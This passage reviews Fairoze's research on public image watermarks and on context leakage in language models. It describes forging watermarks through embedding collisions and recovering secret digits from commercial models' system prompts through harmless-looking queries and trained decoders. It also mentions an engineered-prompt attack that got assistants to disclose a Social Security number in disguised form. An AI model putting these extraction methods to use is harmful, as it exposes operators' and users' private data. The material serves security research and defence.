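To survive such changes, the signature has to cover something that compression or resizing barely alters. The second scheme uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Similar images should get similar lists. Suppose the embedding of a photograph is (0.80, 0.60). After compression it might be (0.79, 0.61), while an unrelated photograph might give (−0.60, 0.80). A common similarity measure scales each list to length 1, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products. The compressed copy scores almost 1 and the unrelated photograph scores 0, so a threshold of 0.9 would separate them.

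Fairoze and colleagues combine an embedding model with a digital signature and an ordinary robust watermark, which serves only to carry data. To mark an image $x$, the provider does three things:

1. Compute the embedding $e = \mathrm{Embed}(x)$.
2. Sign it to get $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, e)$, where $sk$ is the secret key.
3. Hide both $\sigma$ and $e$ in the image with the robust watermark.

The detector extracts $\sigma$ and $e$ from a candidate image $x^*$ and computes a fresh embedding of that image. It accepts if both of these hold, where $pk$ is the public key:

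$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, e, \sigma)=\text{true} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Compare}(e, \mathrm{Embed}(x^*))=\text{true}$$

The image has to carry the original embedding $e$ because a signature is valid only for the exact data that was signed, and compression shifts the embedding slightly. The detector verifies the signature on $e$, then separately checks whether the embedding of the image it received is close enough to $e$.

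The proof of unforgeability starts with a forged image that the detector accepts, which must contain a validly signed embedding. If the provider never signed that embedding, the attacker has forged a signature, which a secure signature scheme rules out. If the provider signed it for a different-looking image, the two images share an embedding, which a collision-resistant embedding would rule out. The finished watermark survives exactly those changes that both the embedding and the data-carrying watermark survive.

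The paper's claim that it "establishes the existence" of a robust public watermark is too strong, because its theorem assumes that a collision-resistant embedding exists. The conflict from the survey also reappears in the definitions. Under the main text's definition, any accepted image other than the exact watermarked one is a forgery, including a legitimate compressed copy. The appendix corrects this by exempting all permitted transformations of genuine images. Someone then has to decide what is permitted, and a small edit that changes a picture's meaning, such as a new number on a road sign, could be wrongly allowed.

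### Making different images collide

A public detector gives everyone, including attackers, the embedding model. An attacker can start with an unrelated picture and compute, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would bring the picture's embedding closer to that of a genuine watermarked image. They adjust every value slightly in that direction and repeat until the embeddings match, then copy the genuine signature and embedding into the new picture. The detector finds a valid signature and a matching embedding, so it accepts the picture.

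Fairoze and colleagues tried this on ten families of embedding models with 24 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They took photographs from Copydays, a dataset for detecting copied images, and paired each one with a heavily altered version of itself and with a different photograph. They then ran a 20-step attack meant to push the matching pairs apart and pull the unrelated pairs together. They tested six limits on how far the attack could change each colour value, from 1 to 32 on the 255-point scale.

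They scored each model by ROC AUC, which is the probability that the model rates a random matching pair as more similar than a random unrelated pair. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Without an attack, the best version of Meta's DINOv2 scored 0.990 and the best version of SSCD, a model built for copy detection, scored 0.986. When the attack could change colour values by up to 4, SSCD's score fell to 0.057, meaning it rated a matching pair as more similar than an unrelated pair only about 6% of the time.

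That figure combines attacks that pull unrelated images together, which enable forgery, with attacks that push copies apart, which only make the detector miss genuine watermarks. It therefore doesn't measure how often a forger would get past a detector with a fixed threshold. But the scheme needs a negligible chance of forgery, and Fairoze and colleagues concluded that an attacker can efficiently break every model they tested. Apple had the same problem in 2021 with NeuralHash, a system for finding child abuse images. It put its embedding model on users' devices, and researchers soon learned to produce collisions.

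DINOv2 resisted the attack noticeably better than the other models, and across the models, accuracy without an attack correlated weakly but statistically significantly with resistance. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that future models might become resistant as they come closer to human vision, which is optimistic given the thin evidence. They ran one basic 20-step attack with the same settings on every model, and they acknowledge that attacks tailored to a model would probably do more damage, so a model that withstood this attack might not withstand a better one.

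### Later watermarks and the capacity problem

Watermark capacity was also a problem in 2025. TrustMark, a leading open watermark, could carry at most about 200 bits, while a signature at the standard security level takes at least 384 bits, and more commonly 512. The smallest SSCD embedding has 512 numbers, or 4,096 bits even when each is rounded to 8 bits. Fairoze and colleagues still did not expect capacity to be the obstacle. They suggested storing the data in an online database and hiding only a reference to it in the image, though detection would then fail whenever the database was offline.

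They were right about signatures. *README* (Choi et al., 2025) stores 64 bits in each of 64 image patches, enough for a 2,048-bit signature and 2,048 bits of error correction. In *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking*, Yang and Liu (2026) hid a complete signature in video and could verify it in 993 of 1,000 clips. But their signature covers a message, not the video frames, so an attacker can move a valid watermark to a different video.

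Tying the signature to the content remains the hard part. *README* signs a perceptual hash, a short code that, like an embedding, changes only slightly when the image changes slightly. In *MetaSeal*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers can make such hashes collide. They sign information about what the image shows and hide the signature as a visual pattern, such as a QR code, that is visibly damaged if someone tampers with the image.

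*Asymmetric Optical Image Watermarking* (Yang, 2026) avoids storing the embedding. The signer reduces the image to a 255-bit summary of its coarse pattern of light and dark, signs a hash of the summary, and hides the signature in the image with 76 bits of correction data. The verifier computes the summary again from the received image and uses the correction data to repair up to ten wrong bits. This recovers the original summary exactly, so the verifier can check the signature even though the summary isn't stored in the image. The whole payload takes 1,024 bits. In digital tests, at least 997 of 1,000 images still verified after each kind of compression and resizing. Yang also copied 1,000 watermarks to random other images, and none verified.

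In a deliberate attack, Yang searched for a suitable plain image and adjusted it to match a signed summary. All 100 forgeries passed with little visible damage. A stronger summary stopped all 100, but only under a limit on image quality that Yang chose afterwards. Under the other quality measure alone, 87 still succeeded. Some ordinary edits also defeat Yang's watermark. After any of the crops Yang tested, the verifier could read it in fewer than one image in a hundred. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues still described Fairoze's image scheme as possible in principle but intractable without more robust embeddings.

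## The dissertation and research on context leakage, 2025 to 2026

Berkeley published Fairoze's dissertation as a technical report on 14 May 2026. In it, Fairoze asks whether anyone can reliably trace AI-generated content to its source, whether lightweight guardrails can defend a language model, and what happens when a model has to keep a secret that is in its context, the text it reads before it answers.

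In answer to the first question, the watermark papers present a working scheme for text and one for images that still lacks a suitable embedding model. On the second question, Fairoze found that lightweight input filters can be weaker than the models they protect. The third part, on context leakage, later became a separate paper.

Fairoze presents cryptography as the link between the three parts, used both to prove guarantees and to find limits. That description fits the watermarking part best, since the watermarks' security rests on proofs. The privacy part also sets up its attack as a game, but its results are measurements of commercial models and could change with the next release.

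### A guessing game about hidden context

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) appeared as a preprint in August 2026, and the team revised it in November. The paper lists Fairoze at both Berkeley and FAIR, a research group in Meta Superintelligence Labs, and gives a Berkeley email address. Garg and Mahloujifar, who had worked on the text watermark, are co-authors, along with Neal Mangaokar of FAIR and Kamalika Chaudhuri, who did the work at Meta and is now listed at Google DeepMind. The affiliation doesn't show what Fairoze's role at Meta was or how long it lasted. The available public record doesn't show any position after the doctorate.

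AI assistants read calendars, passwords and health records, and they also write emails that strangers receive. Researchers usually test whether an assistant keeps such data private by having a judge, often another language model, look for the secret in the assistant's answers. Fairoze and colleagues asked whether answers that pass this test can still give the secret away through their length, their style or the numbers they contain. They set this up as a game:

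1. The challenger picks a model $M$ and a context $c$ that contains private information.
2. The adversary sends $k$ prompts, one at a time, and receives a response to each.
3. The adversary guesses whether the context has a certain property $\phi$, such as "the secret code begins with 4", and wins if the guess is right.

The adversary sees only the text of the responses, as any customer would. Before the game, they practise on the public version of the model. They write contexts of their own, some with the property and some without, and learn how the responses differ. During the game, they work out how likely the responses $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to prompts $p_1,\dots,p_k$ would be in each case, and choose the likelier one:

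$$L_b = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(r_i \mid p_i, b), \qquad b' = \arg\max_{b\in\{0,1\}} L_b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the context has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Several such guesses together can identify a whole number.

Suppose the secret is 47 and the adversary asks ten times for 20 random two-digit numbers. If the model picked evenly from 00 to 99, a given number would be missing from all 200 with probability $0.99^{200}\approx 0.13$, so about 13 numbers would be missing by chance. If the model also avoids 47, the adversary has narrowed 100 candidates down to about 14. After 1,000 numbers, the chance that any other given number is missing falls to about 0.00004, so 47 is almost certainly the only one absent. Real models don't pick evenly, and a missing number may be one the model rarely writes, so the adversary has to practise first.

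### Recovering secret digits

The team tested eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They put a secret of one, two, four or eight digits in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and told the model never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. For each model and secret length, the team drew 1,000 random secrets and collected ten answers per secret to each of 18 prompt templates. Some templates asked for lists of random numbers, others for a recipe, a quiz or a short paragraph. The team then trained small language models as decoders to predict the secret from the answers.

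The decoders recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At four digits, they recovered 82% of secrets in full from Opus and 44% from Gemini, while a blind guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. Follow-up prompts that used the digits guessed so far raised the Opus figure from 44% to 82% but made recovery from Gemini worse. At eight digits, the best result was 41% of digits correct, for Gemini, against 10% by chance. The leading digit was the easiest to recover, and a decoder could read Gemini's every time.

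GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted the attack. Fairoze and colleagues write that neither leaked above chance at four digits or more. This doesn't quite fit their result at eight digits, where they could guess the first digit more than 30% of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, so Grok 4.1 Fast must have leaked something.

The headline figures are also best cases, taken from the prompt and number of queries that leaked the most for each model and length. An attacker could find these settings by practising, but the figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because recipes, quizzes and conversations revealed almost nothing about a two-digit secret. Every secret in the two-digit test had also appeared in the decoders' training data. This is realistic, since an attacker can easily try all 100 codes in advance, but accuracy was much lower when the team tested secrets the decoder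 had not seen and added other numbers to the context.

| Model | Best case: digits correct (chance 10%) | Unseen secret, labelled as a secret code: fully recovered (chance 1%) | Unseen secret in a cluttered memory file: fully recovered (chance 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 54% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 38% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 49% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 1% | 0.5% |

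The last two columns are rough because they are averages over five runs with only ten test secrets each. The memory file is the closest of these settings to a real assistant, and there only Gemini's secret was still easy to read. In a similar test with labelled four-digit codes, the decoder recovered 1.4% of secrets from Opus, which is 140 times the chance rate but far below 82%. Some of the gap may come from differences in the decoders and prompts rather than from the extra numbers.

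### Why stronger secrecy instructions can leak more

Fairoze and colleagues explain the leak by what they call suppression. A model that has to protect a number writes it less often than chance would predict. For a secret of $N$ digits, they measure this as

$$\text{suppression} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

where $P(\text{secret})$ is how often the secret appears among the $N$-digit numbers the model writes. A model that never writes the secret scores 1, and one that writes it as often as chance predicts scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 at two digits, so it wrote its secret about once in every 270 numbers instead of once in 100.

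When the context held several numbers of the same length, the decoders could recover only the protected one, which fits this explanation well. Across the eight models, those that suppressed their secrets more also leaked more (rank correlation 0.95). But most of that correlation comes from the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret slightly more than Opus but leaked less.

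The wording of the instruction made a large difference for some models. The team trained decoders under one instruction and tested them under others. The decoder got 64% of Opus's digits right under a long, formal confidentiality policy, but only 5%, which is below chance, under a single line asking the model to keep the secret private. The figures were 62% and 17% for GPT-5.4, and near 70% under both for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The low scores might partly reflect decoders trained on a different wording, but that can't explain why the decoder scored higher on Opus under the formal policy than under the wording it was trained on (43%). An operator who insists on secrecy may therefore make a number easier to recover, though each test used only ten secrets.

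The attack also has two requirements that many real secrets would not meet. The adversary has to know how long the secret is, because each decoder outputs a fixed number of digits. The instruction also has to specify the value to protect. If the operator only tells the model to be discreet, the model has no particular number to avoid, so there is nothing for the decoder to recover.

### Leakage in ordinary writing

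To check whether the signal was only in the numbers, the team gave six of the models 178 prompts written by real users, with a one-digit secret in the context, then deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder that compared the meaning of the remaining text still identified Opus's secret 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, the length of the answer was the best clue. Even GPT-5.4 nano leaked a little. Avoiding a digit could affect the rest of the text, for example if a model ends a list at six items so that it doesn't write a 7. But deleting digits leaves words like "seven" in place, so the test doesn't fully rule out that a model sometimes wrote the secret as a word.

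Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar effect with words. They gave a model a secret word such as "violin", told it not to hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second model saw two stories and had to guess which was written with that secret. No story contained the secret word, but for five of the seven models the guesser was right 64% to 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. When Opus 4.6's secret word was "lighthouse", it wrote about an old man polishing a great lens at the top of a spiral staircase.

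When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid anything associated with the word, the stories moved away from it instead. A model hiding "patience" wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding. For six of the seven models, the guesser now picked the wrong story more often than not, so reversing its answers would usually give the right one. Fairoze and colleagues saw the same kind of avoidance with digits. The milder instruction, by contrast, reduced leakage for most models compared with no instruction, because without one they wrote openly about the word. Suppression therefore explains only some of the ways a secret can affect a text.

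Fairoze and colleagues believe they were the first to study this leakage in its own right. However, *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, also reports that harmless questions can reveal hidden context.

Fairoze and colleagues ran their own test with personal information on CIMemories, a benchmark that pairs invented user profiles with everyday tasks, such as writing to a landlord (*Privacy Collapse*, 2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random subsets of 15 memories from one profile and trained a classifier to tell from the model's writing whether each memory had been in the context. The classifier's advantage, its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms, was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that looked for memories stated in the text. In one case, Opus wrote an email explaining a worker's productivity, and the classifier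 detected a memory about books on adoption that the email never mentioned.

These numbers make the practical difference look larger than it is. The classifier found 64% of the memories that were present, but it also wrongly flagged about 32% of those that were absent. When the team made it as cautious as the text-reading judge, it found 14%, compared with the judge's 8%. The test also covers only one invented person, and the attacker needs to know in advance which memories to look for.

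### Does leakage grow with capability?

In both the dissertation and the paper, Fairoze argues that more capable models leak more, and that leakage comes from following instructions well rather than from a flaw developers can patch. The comparison between models gives this some support, since at each of the four companies the flagship leaked more digits than the cheaper model. Holtzman and West found the same pattern in open models of known size. They detected no leakage from Meta's Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but with the 70-billion version the guesser was right 84% of the time.

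The direct evidence is thinner. Fairoze and colleagues compared the models' ratings on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, with how varied the models' digits were, which is not a measure of leakage. The correlation was −0.81 across eight models, and it loses statistical significance without either Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They call the link fragile and only suggestive in the appendix but state it as a finding in the abstract.

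They also followed one open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, through its stages of training and measured how uncertain a decoder remained about a two-digit secret. The uncertainty fell from 2.91 bits for the base model to 1.37 bits at the end of training, so later training increased leakage. But if these figures use the same scale as the rest of the paper, where 6.64 bits means that the answers reveal nothing, more than half of the information was leaking before the model had any training in following instructions. A base model may simply copy numbers from its context, which would be a different problem from suppression.

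The resistant models may leak less because they follow instructions less closely or because their developers trained them differently, and eight models are too few to tell. The team collected its main data in April 2026, and xAI retired both Grok models in May, so the later tests left them out. By late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues were comparing Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). Repeating the experiment on these newer models would test the claim more directly.

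### Possible defences

The team also tested an active attack, using engineered prompts to make assistants built on two of the models reveal a Social Security number in disguised form, although both refused direct requests. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that output filters, privacy instructions and current safety training are not enough. An effective defence would make a model's answers roughly the same whatever the secret is. For a small set of possible secrets, such as PINs, they suggest training the model to write the protected number exactly as often as any other. If that worked, this kind of leakage could be patched. Nobody can list every possible free-text secret, and the team doesn't know whether training on many examples would carry over to new ones. They did not test simpler measures, such as adding noise to answers or making them all the same length.

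Holtzman and West gave the model a decoy, a second word to concentrate on. With Llama 4, the guesser's accuracy on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, which is about chance, and the decoy leaked instead. The decoy helped less with Opus and DeepSeek.

An operator could also keep private data out of the context whenever a task doesn't need it, since a model can't leak what it hasn't read. But it isn't always clear in advance which data are sensitive. For *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 cases in which a private fact emerges only from several conversations together. One conversation might mention an appointment date, another a booking code, and a third that the code stands for a counselling programme. During tasks that didn't call for the private fact, an assistant stated it outright in 6% to 14% of cases with six memory systems, and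 in 23% with the full history in its context.
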